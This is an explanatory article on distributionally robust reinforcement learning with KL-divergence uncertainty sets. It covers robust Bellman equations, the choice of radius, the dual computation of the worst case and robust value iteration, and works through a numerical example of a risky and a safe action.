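# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning with KL-divergence balls, and how it differs from distributional reinforcement learning

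## What is robust reinforcement learning trying to protect against?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible over time. Robust reinforcement learning deals with agents that have to act in an environment different from the one they learned in. Even a small difference, such as a change of a few percentage points in the chance that a robot's grip slips, can make the plan that was best in the original environment perform poorly in the new one. The usual remedy is to take a model of the environment, add similar models that might be true instead, and look for the behaviour whose worst result across all these models is best.

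### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical description of such an environment is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it with five parts. The first two are a set of states (the position of a self-driving car, the health of a patient) and a set of actions (a direction to steer, a drug to prescribe). The third is the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The fourth is the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′. The fifth is the discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

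A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form it assigns one action π(s) to each state, though it may also assign probabilities to several. Following a policy produces a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), here 100, is called the effective horizon and roughly measures how far ahead rewards matter to the agent.

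Because the transitions are random, the return is random too: two runs of the same policy from the same state can end with different totals. The value function is the average over those runs,

V^π(s) = E[ G | s₀ = s ],

where E stands for the expectation when the agent follows π and the environment moves according to P. Values obey a consistency rule named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands next:

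V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′),

with the sum running over all next states s′. For the best possible policy, the action is whichever one makes the right-hand side largest:

V⋆(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V⋆(s′) ].

This reduces a problem about an infinite sequence of decisions to one choice per state. It is also easy to solve in principle. We can start from any guess for V⋆ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, which multiplies the largest error by at most γ each time. But this procedure takes P as given.

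A single decision shows how an error in the transition probabilities can change which action is best. A risky action leads to a state of value 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state of value 0 with probability 0.1. A safe action always leads to a state of value 8. Neither action gives an immediate reward, and the discount can be left out because it scales both sides equally. The risky action has a mean value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than 8, so an agent using the Bellman equation chooses it. If the failure probability were 0.2, the two actions would tie, and above 0.2 the safe action would be better.

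### Two ways for the model to be wrong

The designer usually gets the 0.1 by dividing the number of observed failures by the number of attempts. In *Robust dynamic programming*, a paper on which much of the later theory rests, Iyengar (2002) complained that practitioners then ignored the statistical error in such estimates and computed the optimal policy as if they were exact. Suppose the 0.1 comes from one failure in ten trials. An action that really fails 30 per cent of the time, and is therefore worth only 7, will show at most one failure in ten trials about 15 per cent of the time. Optimising makes this worse, because choosing the highest estimated value among many actions favours those that happened to fail less often in the data than they normally would.

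In a longer problem it is hard to tell by inspection how much an error matters. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that values depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way (the formula involves inverting a matrix), so a policy that does well under the estimated model comes with no assurance about models close by. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) gives an inequality that at least limits the damage when a simulator stands in for the real environment. In words:

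(1 − γ)² × (average gap in value) ≤ γ × (largest reward) × (average gap in transition probabilities).

Both averages are over the states that the policy visits in the real environment, and the gap in transition probabilities is the sum of the absolute differences across next states. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards are between 0 and 1, and the gap is 0.01, which amounts to shifting half a percentage point of probability from some next states to others. Under this inequality, the gap in value can be as large as 99. No policy in such a problem is worth more than 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. With γ = 0.9, the same gap in probabilities gives a limit of 0.9 against a maximum value of 10, which is a much more useful guarantee. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, but over a long horizon even a small error in P could cause a large loss.

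More data reduces estimation error. Ten failures in a hundred trials, for example, practically rule out a true failure rate of 0.3. But no amount of old data can show how the environment will change. A thousand trials in a laboratory give a precise estimate of the failure rate there, but the rate may still be 0.3 where the robot goes to work if the gripper wears out or the floor is wet.

Most of the examples come from robotics. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that engineers train policies in simulation because physical trials are expensive, but performance then drops on the real machine because a simulation rarely captures all of the physics. For example, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) mentions that most simulators treat an action as taking effect instantly, while real mechanical parts lag. The environment may also keep changing after deployment,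 and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) covers this case by allowing transitions to vary over time.

A wrong model does not always lead to a bad result, though. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a policy does in the two. In the example, a policy that takes the safe action has no performance gap, no matter how much the risky action's failure rate changes. Robust methods try to reduce the performance gap by finding a policy that loses less performance to the model's errors, without correcting the model itself.

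### The worst model in a set

The nominal model, written P0, is the set of transition probabilities the designer starts from, either estimated from data or given by a simulator. The designer then defines an uncertainty set U around P0, containing every transition model the policy must withstand. Many papers, including *DR-SAC* (2025), which adapts a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for robustness, call U an ambiguity set. A common choice for U is a ball around P0 whose radius is measured in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

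The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst model in the set, and the aim is to make that as high as possible:

max over π of [ min over P in U of V^π(s; P) ],

where V^π(s; P) is the value of π when the environment follows P. Iyengar reads this max-min objective as a game. The decision maker commits to a policy, an adversary looks at it, and the adversary then picks the model in U that hurts it most. Grand-Clément notes that the adversary also goes by the name "Nature". Nobody has to believe that the environment is hostile. The adversary is a device for computing a floor: if the true model lies somewhere in U, the policy cannot do worse in expectation than it does against the adversary.

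In the example, suppose the safe action's outcome is certain and U allows the risky action any failure probability up to some ceiling. With a ceiling of 0.15, the adversary picks 0.15, and the risky action is worth 8.5, which is still better than the safe action. With a ceiling of 0.3, the risky action is worth 7, and the robust policy switches to the safe action. This switch lowers expected value by 1 if the nominal model was right, but raises it by 1 if the failure rate really is 0.3.

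The size of the set is therefore critical, and how to choose it depends on which error is at issue. Statistics can help with estimation error. Iyengar builds his sets as confidence regions, which shrink as observations accumulate. Grand-Clément adds a guarantee: if the set contains the true model with probability 95 per cent, then with at least that probability the policy does no worse in reality than its computed robust value. No such method exists for a change in the environment, so someone has to judge how large the change might be. A set that is too wide protects against models that will never occur. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* identifies this conservatism as the standard drawback of worst-case design, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, make the same criticism of a popular kind of set that confines each transition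 probability to its own interval.

The max-min objective looks much harder than the ordinary problem, since the adversary chooses a whole model and the policy has to anticipate it. Under suitable conditions it still breaks up into one decision per state. The result is the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

Here U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions the adversary may choose from when the agent takes action a in state s. The only change from the ordinary equation is the inner minimum, which replaces an average under P with the smallest average the set allows. Satia and Lave studied problems of this type as early as 1973. Iyengar proved the equation in the early 2000s for sets in which the adversary's choice at one state-action pair does not limit its choice at another, and Nilim and El Ghaoui arrived at a version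 with costs in place of rewards. Chen and colleagues explain that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges as it does in the ordinary case, with the same factor γ. The robust version also requires finding the inner minimum for every state and action on every pass.

The adversary in the equation may choose a different distribution each time the agent returns to the same state and action. That suits an environment that drifts, but an estimation error is fixed, and an adversary restricted to one fixed model has fewer ways to do harm. Iyengar showed that both adversaries reduce the value of a stationary policy, which applies the same rule at every step, to the same number. The distinction does matter for a policy that learns as it goes, because such a policy can identify the fixed model and adapt to it.

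### Chance and ignorance

Someone about to take the risky action does not know whether it will fail this time, and may not know whether 0.1 is the right probability of failure. Following the decision analysis literature, Iyengar uses "uncertainty" for random outcomes with known probabilities and "ambiguity" for unknown probabilities. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction but calls the first case "risk". The usual term "uncertainty set" is unfortunate, since such a set describes what Iyengar would call ambiguity.

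The ordinary value function handles known chance by averaging, so the one-in-ten prospect of ending up with nothing only lowers the mean from 10 to 9. The max-min objective treats known chance the same way. If the designer is sure of the 0.1, the uncertainty set contains only the nominal model, the adversary has no alternative model to choose, and the robust policy takes the gamble. It chooses the safe action only when the probability itself is uncertain enough. Someone who would refuse the gamble even with known odds is concerned about the spread of outcomes under one model, which the robust objective does not directly address.

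Robust reinforcement learning is the broad term for methods that seek good behaviour despite a mismatch with the assumed environment, whether the mismatch is in the transitions, outside forces, the agent's actions or its observations. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning treats the unknown as a probability distribution and guards against the worst one in a set, as in the max-min objective above. Distributional reinforcement learning has a similar name, but it works with one fixed model and learns the whole probability distribution of the return G, whereas ordinary methods learn only its mean.

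## What does a KL ball around a model contain?

In the example of the risky and the safe action, the uncertainty set was an upper limit on one failure probability. That works with two outcomes, but a state with a hundred possible successors would need a limit for each. A KL ball needs only one number, the radius δ, which limits how far the whole next-state distribution may move from the nominal one. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust Markov decision processes, describes KL as the most prevalent divergence of its family in the field.

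The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution P from the nominal distribution P0, also known as relative entropy, is

KL(P‖P0) = Σ P(s′) log( P(s′) / P0(s′) ),

where the sum runs over the next states and log is the natural logarithm. A state with P(s′) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

The nominal model of the risky action has a 0.9 chance of success and a 0.1 chance of failure. For a model with a failure probability of 0.2, the divergence is

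0.8 log(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444.

Each logarithm compares an outcome's probability under P with its probability under P0, and the sum averages these comparisons over outcomes drawn from P. KL divergence therefore measures how quickly evidence against P0 would accumulate in data from P. If the risky action really fails 20 per cent of the time, each trial adds 0.0444 on average to the log-odds against the nominal model, so evidence of 20 to 1 takes about 67 trials. For a model at the edge of a ball with δ = 0.1, it takes about 30.

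"Ball" is a loose word for such a set, because KL divergence is not a distance. It isn't symmetric, since swapping the two models above changes the result from 0.0444 to 0.0367. It also violates the triangle inequality, under which a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. The divergence of a failure probability of 0.3 from one of 0.1 is 0.1537, but the divergences of 0.3 from 0.2 and of 0.2 from 0.1 add up to only 0.0282 + 0.0444 = 0.0726. The nominal model is also not in the middle of the ball. With δ = 0.1, the ball contains every failure probability from about 0.001 to 0.257, so it extends much further above 0.1 than below it.

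### The order of the arguments

Since KL divergence isn't symmetric, there are two ways to draw a ball around P0, and Nilim and El Ghaoui describe both:

- the relative-entropy set, KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ
- the likelihood set, KL(P0‖P) ≤ δ

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of worst-case optimisation over probability distributions, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) use the name Kullback–Leibler only for the first set and stress that the two sets are different. The difference looks small for the risky action, since with δ = 0.1 the likelihood set contains failure probabilities from 0.017 to 0.282, which is close to the range above. The difference becomes important when the nominal model gives some transition a probability of zero.

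In the relative-entropy set, such a transition stays impossible. If P gives any probability to a state where P0(s′) = 0, the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite, and so is the divergence. The nominal model of the safe action puts all its probability on the state of value 8, so its KL ball contains only that distribution, whether δ is 0.1 or 1,000. An agent that uses this set will treat the safe action as perfectly safe even if the designer raises δ to make the agent more cautious.

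A tiny nominal probability has a very different effect from zero. If the nominal model gave the safe action a failure probability of 0.001, a ball with δ = 0.1 would include failure probabilities up to about 0.037. Yet almost the same data could produce an estimate of either 0.001 or zero. Nilim and El Ghaoui avoid the problem by assuming that the reference distribution in their relative-entropy set is positive everywhere. Raw frequencies violate this assumption whenever a possible next state is missing from the data. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which uses KL sets to guide exploration, handles zeros by measuring the divergence from corrected frequencies, which need not add up to one.

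By contrast, a model in the likelihood set can allow transitions that the nominal model rules out. The divergence weights each logarithm by P0, so a state with P0(s′) = 0 contributes nothing, however much probability P gives it. The divergence increases only because P takes that probability away from other states. Suppose the safe action keeps its usual outcome with probability p. The divergence is then log(1/p), which is at most δ when p is at least exp(−δ). The remaining probability, up to 1 − exp(−δ), can go to a state never observed after the safe action. With δ = 0.1, that is about 9.5 per cent. No model in the set can remove a transition that the nominal model allows, because the divergence becomes infinite as P(s′) approaches zero there.

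*Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Filippi, Cappé and Garivier, 2010) calculates how much of this allowance the most extreme model in the likelihood set uses. The paper's agent assumes the best model in the set, to encourage exploration, but reversing the sign of the values gives the adversary's problem. The extreme model gives the never-seen state probability 1 − exp(f − δ), where f shrinks towards zero as that state's value moves further beyond the values of the observed outcomes. If f is δ or more, the state gets no probability. For the risky action with δ = 0.1, an unseen state of value −1 would get no probability and one of value −5 would get about 2.7 per cent. For an action with a single observed outcome, f is zero and the adversary can use the whole allowance.

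Which behaviour is preferable depends on why the nominal model gives a transition zero probability. Some transitions are impossible, such as a robot crossing a room in one time step, and guarding against them only makes the policy more conservative. Others are possible but missing from the model because too little data was collected. The KL ball keeps both kinds at zero, so it suits a designer who trusts the nominal model about which transitions can happen and doubts only how likely they are.

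### Choosing the radius from data

Iyengar gives a formula for δ when the nominal model consists of observed frequencies. Suppose the data contain n observations of a state-action pair, and let P be the true next-state distribution. As n grows, 2n × KL(P‖P0) approaches a chi-square distribution with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom, where |S| is the number of states. This is a standard distribution with tabulated quantiles, so a set with 95 per cent confidence has the radius

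δ = (95 per cent quantile of chi-square with |S| − 1 degrees of freedom) / (2n).

With two outcomes there is one degree of freedom and the quantile is 3.84, so the radius δ is 0.096 after 20 trials and 0.038 after 50. With 100 states the quantile is about 123, and the radius falls to 0.096 after about 640 observations of the same state-action pair.

Counting every state can make the ball too large. One of Iyengar's experiments had 100 states, but each could lead to at most 40 of them. With 40 possible successors, there are 39 degrees of freedom and the quantile is about 55, so counting all 100 states more than doubles the radius. The designer can use the smaller number only if they know in advance how many successors are possible.

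The chi-square result is also an approximation, and it is poor when an outcome is rare. If the risky action's true failure probability is 0.1 and the designer makes 20 trials, there is a 12 per cent chance that none of them fails. The nominal model then gives failure zero probability, and so does every model in the KL ball. Adding up the binomial probabilities shows that the supposed 95 per cent set contains the true model only about 87 per cent of the time. With 50 trials this rises to 96 per cent. But if the true failure probability is 0.01, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of 50 trials fails, and the set contains the true model only 39 per cent of the time.

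The likelihood set does much better in that last case. With the same radius of 0.038, it contains the true distribution about 99 per cent of the time, because even after 50 trials without a failure it allows failure probabilities up to 3.8 per cent. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes KL sets and related sets as easy to calibrate to observed transitions. For the relative-entropy order, calibrating this way is safe only if every outcome that matters has already occurred several times.

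The name "likelihood set" comes from Nilim and El Ghaoui's derivation, which keeps every model under which the observed transitions are likely enough. The log-likelihood of n observations is lower under a model P than under the observed frequencies P0 by exactly n × KL(P0‖P). With n = 20 and δ = 0.096, this difference is at most 1.92, so the set contains every model that makes the data at most 6.8 times less likely than the nominal model does. Nilim and El Ghaoui suggest setting the cutoff by resampling the data or using a large-sample approximation.

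Some guarantees for this order also hold at finite n. *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy* (2019) bounds the probability that KL(P0‖P) exceeds a given level, and *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) lists confidence regions among the uses of such bounds. According to *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021), the upper tail behaves much like the chi-square tail once n is comparable to the number of outcomes, whatever their probabilities. Filippi and colleagues use a radius of C/n, where n is the number of visits so far, and choose the constant C so that, with high probability, the true model stays inside the set throughout learning.

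Kuhn and colleagues also report that the likelihood set, with a radius that shrinks like 1/n, gives the least conservative confidence bound on an expected loss when n is large. So I think the statistical case for KL(P0‖P) is stronger if estimation error is the only concern. Much of the work on robust reinforcement learning uses KL(P‖P0) anyway.

### Choosing the radius for a changed environment

These formulas account only for estimation error, not for a change in the environment. After 1,000 laboratory trials, Iyengar's formula gives δ = 0.0019. If 10 per cent of the trials failed, the ball contains failure probabilities up to about 0.119. The wet floor's failure probability of 0.3 has a divergence of 0.154 from the nominal model, about 80 times the radius. More laboratory trials would shrink the ball and put the wet floor's probability even further outside it.

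*Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (Wang, Zou and Wang, 2024) addresses the mismatch between a simulator and the real environment, and treats the radius as a given "uncertainty level". A designer who has to choose the radius could work backwards from a concrete case. For example, if the nominal failure probability is 0.1, δ has to be at least 0.154 to cover a failure probability of 0.3. But the same δ allows different relative changes for different actions. With δ = 0.1, a nominal probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.72, one of 0.1 to 0.257, and one of 0.01 to about 0.08, roughly eight times its nominal value. A radius that seems sensible for common events may therefore be very pessimistic about rare ones, except those with a nominal probability of zero, which stay at zero.

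### Other kinds of ball

KL divergence belongs to a family known as φ-divergences. Each member has the form

D(P, P0) = Σ P0(s′) φ( P(s′) / P0(s′) ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. For KL(P‖P0), φ(t) = t log t − t + 1. Putting a small probability m on a state that P0 rules out costs m times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. This limit is infinite for KL(P‖P0), which is why no finite radius is enough. For KL(P0‖P) it is 1.

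Total variation and chi-square divergence are also common choices. The total variation distance is half the sum of |P(s′) − P0(s′)|, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P0 give to any event. Its limit is 1/2, so it allows new transitions. The chi-square divergence is the sum of (P(s′) − P0(s′))² / P0(s′), and its limit is infinite. At a radius of 0.1, the four sets give the adversary the following choices in the example.

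| Set | Failure probability of the risky action | Most the safe action can lose to another state |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖P0) ≤ 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.257 | 0 |
| KL(P0‖P) ≤ 0.1 | 0.017 to 0.282 | 0.095 |
| Chi-square ≤ 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.195 | 0 |
| Total variation ≤ 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.1 |

*Practicable Robust Stochastic Optimization under Divergence Measures* (2021) explains that an adversary "suppresses" an outcome by making it impossible and "pops" one by making it possible. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that total variation allows both, whereas KL divergence allows only suppression. Suppression can need a large radius. For example, δ has to reach log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, to make success impossible for the risky action.

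The same radius can produce different amounts of caution in different rows of the table. Iyengar uses the inequality log(1 + x) ≤ x to show that KL(P‖P0) is never larger than the chi-square divergence, so a chi-square ball fits inside the KL ball of the same radius. He calls the chi-square ball a "conservative" approximation. The term is confusing because a smaller set gives the adversary fewer options and produces a less cautious policy. In the example, the chi-square ball stops at 0.195, just short of the 0.2 at which the two actions tie, while the KL ball extends well past 0.2.

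Calibrating each set to the same data removes most of this gap. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the general radius as φ″(1)/(2n) times the chi-square quantile, provided φ is smooth enough near 1. The factor φ″(1) is 1 for both orders of KL and 2 for the chi-square divergence. After 20 trials, the KL radius is 0.096 and the chi-square radius is 0.192. The KL ball then reaches a failure probability of about 0.25, and the chi-square ball about 0.23.

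Pinsker's inequality gives a set on the outside of the KL ball:

Σ |P(s′) − P0(s′)| ≤ √(2 KL(P‖P0)).

The left-hand side is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation. With δ = 0.1, the L1 distance is at most 0.447, so a total-variation ball of radius 0.224 contains the whole KL ball. Iyengar gives the limit as √(2 ln(2) δ), which would be 0.372 here. That constant is correct for divergences measured with base-2 logarithms, but his chi-square calibration needs natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, his L1 set is too small to contain the KL ball. For example, the KL ball around a nominal probability of 0.5 reaches 0.72, an L1 distance of 0.44. Filippi and colleagues use the constant for natural logarithms.

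However, replacing a KL ball with the total-variation ball around it gives the adversary more power. With a radius of 0.224, the adversary could make the safe action lead to the worst state in the whole problem 22 per cent of the time, which no KL ball around the same nominal model would allow.

The shape of the ball also affects how smoothly the extreme model changes as the values change. An L1 ball has corners, and the extreme model sits at one of them. Filippi and colleagues illustrate this with three states that have nominal probabilities 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65. Their agent seeks as much probability as possible on the third state, which has value 1. If the first two states have values 0 and 0.05, the extreme model in an L1 ball of radius 0.2 moves 0.1 of probability from the first state to the third. If the second value falls to −0.05, the extreme model moves the 0.1 from the second state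 instead. A KL ball has a curved boundary, so its extreme model shifts gradually.

They also tested an exploration algorithm based on the likelihood set against an older one based on L1 balls. In one test, RiverSwim, an agent has to swim upstream through six states in a row to reach a large reward. The L1 algorithm never stops giving some probability to a direct jump to the best state, even after much evidence that no such jump exists. The KL algorithm stops once its radius is small enough, and it lost less reward on average over 20 runs. This was a test of exploration, so it doesn't show that KL balls make better robust policies, but an adversary with an L1 ball could also keep giving probability to impossible jumps.

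None of these divergences takes into account how close two states are. Suppose a robot stopped at 1.00, 1.02 and 1.05 metres in three trials. A KL ball around these observations contains only distributions over those three exact positions, so a stop at 1.03 metres has zero probability, just like a stop at 3 metres. *Ambiguity set and learning via Bregman and Wasserstein* (2017) notes that if the true distribution is continuous, it always lies outside a KL ball centred on observed data. The problem is much less serious if the nominal model is a simulator whose noise gives every position some probability density.

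A Wasserstein ball is the usual alternative. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand and measure the difference between them by the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If work is mass times distance, a radius of 0.01 metres lets the adversary shift every outcome by 1 centimetre, or move 0.5 per cent of the probability by 2 metres. The adversary can add new states, but the farther away they are, the less probability it can move to them. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that KL sets leave out too many relevant distributions because they exclude new states. Reversing the order of the arguments in the KL divergence, which gives the likelihood set, only partly helps, since the worst distribution in that set adds at most one new point.

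Wasserstein balls are more flexible, but the designer has to choose a sensible distance between states, and *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) acknowledges that Wasserstein distances are harder to handle analytically. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) notes that the guarantees then available for Wasserstein sets tightened at a rate of n^(−1/d) for n samples of d-dimensional data, compared with n^(−1/2) for φ-divergences. In six dimensions, halving the error would take 64 times as much data at the first rate and four times as much at the second.

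## How is the worst case inside a KL ball computed?

KL balls remain popular despite these drawbacks, partly because their worst case is easy to compute. For every state and action, the robust Bellman equation requires the smallest expected next-state value over all distributions in the ball. With a KL ball, finding this value reduces to a search over a single number, however many next states there are, instead of a search over distributions with one unknown probability for each possible next state.

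Nilim and El Ghaoui found this reduction first, and their journal article on the subject is *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Iyengar derived the formula independently for finite state spaces but credits them with the result. Hu and Hong proved it for continuous and unbounded distributions as well in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2013).

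### From a whole distribution to one number

For a given state and action, the adversary's problem is to

minimise Σ P(s′) V(s′) subject to Σ P(s′) log( P(s′) / P0(s′) ) ≤ δ,

where the probabilities P(s′) must also add up to one. Lagrange's method replaces the limit on the divergence with a price. The adversary may now choose any distribution, but each unit of divergence costs λ:

L(P, λ) = E_P[V] + λ ( KL(P‖P0) − δ ).

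The price λ is the dual variable, and it can't be negative. For a fixed positive λ, the best distribution for the adversary is the one at which the derivative of L with respect to each P(s′) is zero. With a second multiplier μ to keep the total probability at one, this condition is

V(s′) + λ ( log( P(s′) / P0(s′) ) + 1 ) − μ = 0.

Solving for P(s′) gives P0(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) times a constant that is the same for every next state. Dividing by the total fixes the constant:

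P_λ(s′) = P0(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ].

This reweighting is called exponential tilting. If one next state is worth d less than another, tilting multiplies the odds of the worse state against the better one by exp(d/λ). The tilt is therefore strong when λ is small and becomes negligible as λ grows. Every next state that was possible under P0 remains possible.

The last step is to put P_λ back into L. The logarithm of P_λ(s′)/P0(s′) is −V(s′)/λ − log Z(λ), so the divergence of P_λ is −E[V]/λ − log Z(λ), with the expectation taken under P_λ. Multiplied by λ, its first term cancels the expected value in L, which leaves

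g(λ) = −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ.

The smallest expectation in the ball is the largest value of this function:

min of E_P[V] over KL(P‖P0) ≤ δ = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P0[ exp(−V/λ) ] − λδ }.

At λ = 0 the function takes its limiting value, the lowest value of any reachable next state. The proof in Iyengar's technical report drops the minus sign from the exponent partway through, but the formula in the lemma is correct.

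The reason for maximising over λ is easiest to see from an identity that holds for every distribution P with finite divergence from P0:

E_P[V] + λ KL(P‖P0) = −λ log Z(λ) + λ KL(P‖P_λ).

The last term is never negative. If P lies in the ball, subtracting λδ from both sides shows that g(λ) is at most E_P[V]. So g(λ) never exceeds the worst case for any λ. They are equal if P_λ lies on the edge of the ball, because P_λ is then a permitted choice for the adversary and both inequalities become equalities. As λ falls from infinity towards zero, the divergence of P_λ rises continuously from zero to log(1/q), where q is the nominal probability of the worst reachable next state. So for any radius below log(1/q), some λ puts P_λ on the edge.

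An inaccurate λ therefore makes the agent more cautious, never less. Nilim and El Ghaoui's algorithm likewise may slightly overestimate the worst expected cost but never underestimates it.

The formula also uses only an expectation under P0, so a designer with a simulator can estimate it from simulated transitions without running the adversary's model. Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) use the formula this way in *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning*, and they also let the adversary change the reward distribution. The rewards have their own KL ball and dual variable, so each state and action requires two searches, each over a single number.

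Hu and Hong minimize costs, so their exponent has a plus sign. Their result requires the expectation of exp(cost/λ) to be finite for at least one λ. If very large costs are so likely that no such λ exists, the worst expected cost is infinite however small the ball. A heavy tail of very low values would similarly make the worst expected value negative infinity here, but bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1 keep the values bounded.

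### The worst case for the risky action

With δ = 0.1, the best λ for the risky action (worth 10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise 0) is about 8.81. Tilting leaves the weight of failure at 0.1, since exp(0) = 1, and reduces the weight of success to 0.9 × exp(−10/8.81) = 0.289. Dividing by the total weight gives a failure probability of 0.1/0.389, or about 0.257, which is the highest value the ball allows.

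The expected value under this model is 10 × 0.743 = 7.43. The dual formula gives the same number:

−8.81 × log(0.389) − 8.81 × 0.1 = 8.31 − 0.88 = 7.43.

Other choices of λ give lower results, such as 7.03 for λ = 5 and 6.74 for λ = 20. The safe action is still worth 8, so the robust policy takes it, even though the risky action has a higher nominal value, 9.

We could have found 0.257 by solving for the failure probability directly, because there are only two outcomes. With a hundred next states, the edge of the ball is a 98-dimensional surface, but solving the dual still means searching over only one variable, λ.

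The dual variable λ also measures how sensitive the worst-case value is to the radius δ, since a small increase in δ lowers that value by about λ times the increase. Raising δ from 0.10 to 0.11 lowers the risky action's worst-case value by roughly 0.09. The two actions tie when the worst-case failure probability is 0.2, at δ = 0.0444.

That threshold lies between two of the radii obtained earlier from Iyengar's chi-square formula. Suppose 10 per cent of the trials fail in each case. After 20 trials, δ is 0.096 and the risky action's worst-case value is about 7.47, so the robust policy avoids the action. After 50 trials, δ is 0.038 and the worst-case value is about 8.08, so the robust policy takes it. The decision switches at about 43 trials only because there is more data, since the estimated failure rate stays the same.

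### Robust value iteration

In a problem with many steps, the next-state values V(s′) are themselves unknown. Robust value iteration finds them by the same kind of repeated updating as the ordinary method:

1. Start with any values V, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state s and action a, find the λ that maximises g(λ), using the nominal distribution P0(· | s, a) and the current V. Let W(s, a) be the maximum.
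3. Replace V(s) with the largest r(s, a) + γ W(s, a) over all actions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no value changes by more than a chosen tolerance.
5. In each state, choose the action with the largest r(s, a) + γ W(s, a).

In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) run this procedure with observed frequencies in place of P0.

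Step 2 can use bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain the answer. The slope of g at λ equals KL(P_λ‖P0) − δ, so each iteration checks whether the tilted distribution lies inside the ball. λ is too small if the distribution lies outside the ball and too large if it lies strictly inside. Iyengar shows that the best λ is at most the range of the next-state values divided by δ, so the search can use that as its upper limit.

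For the risky action, the search starts with the interval from 0 to 10/0.1 = 100. The tilted distributions at 50, 25 and 12.5 all lie inside the ball, and the one at 6.25 lies outside, so four tests narrow λ to between 6.25 and 12.5. Iyengar also gives a limit on the number of halvings:

log₂( (range of values) × max(δ, |δ + log q|) / (2 × accuracy × δ) ), rounded up.

With q = 0.1, computing the worst-case value to within 0.001 takes at most 17 halvings. The number of halvings grows logarithmically with the accuracy, so a result ten times as accurate takes only three or four more.

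The procedure converges for the same reason as ordinary value iteration. If two sets of guesses, U and V, differ by at most c in any state, their expectations under any one distribution P also differ by at most c. If P is the worst distribution for V, the adversary facing U could also choose it, so the worst expectation of U is at most c above the worst expectation of V. Swapping U and V gives the opposite inequality. Choosing the best action can't widen the difference, and the discount multiplies it by γ. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and repeated passes converge to the same solution from any starting point. Iyengar's proof doesn't require the set to be a KL ball, as long as the adversary can choose separately at each state and action.

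The example can be extended to many steps. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 each time it attempts a lift and stops earning after its grip slips. If γ = 0.9 and the grip slips on 10 per cent of attempts, the nominal value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.26. Starting from zero, robust value iteration with δ = 0.1 gives 1.00, 1.67, 2.12 and 2.42 on its first four passes and converges to 3.02.

The worst failure probability is 0.257 on every pass after the first, but the best λ grows from 0.88 to 2.66 as the difference between working and having slipped gets larger. The algorithm therefore has to find λ again for every state, action and pass, while the designer sets δ only once. The adversary can use the full radius at each lift, so its effect accumulates. The robust value is 43 per cent below the nominal value in this version, compared with 17 per cent for the single gamble.

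### What robustness adds to the cost

Nilim and El Ghaoui conclude that robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost". Their method takes on the order of log(1/ε) times as much work as ordinary value iteration to compute a policy within ε of the optimum. This factor hardly depends on the number of states, so it has little effect on how the method scales with them. The extra work is still noticeable in practice, because an ordinary update computes one weighted average for each state and action, whereas 17 halvings require 17 passes over the next states, each with exponentials to evaluate.

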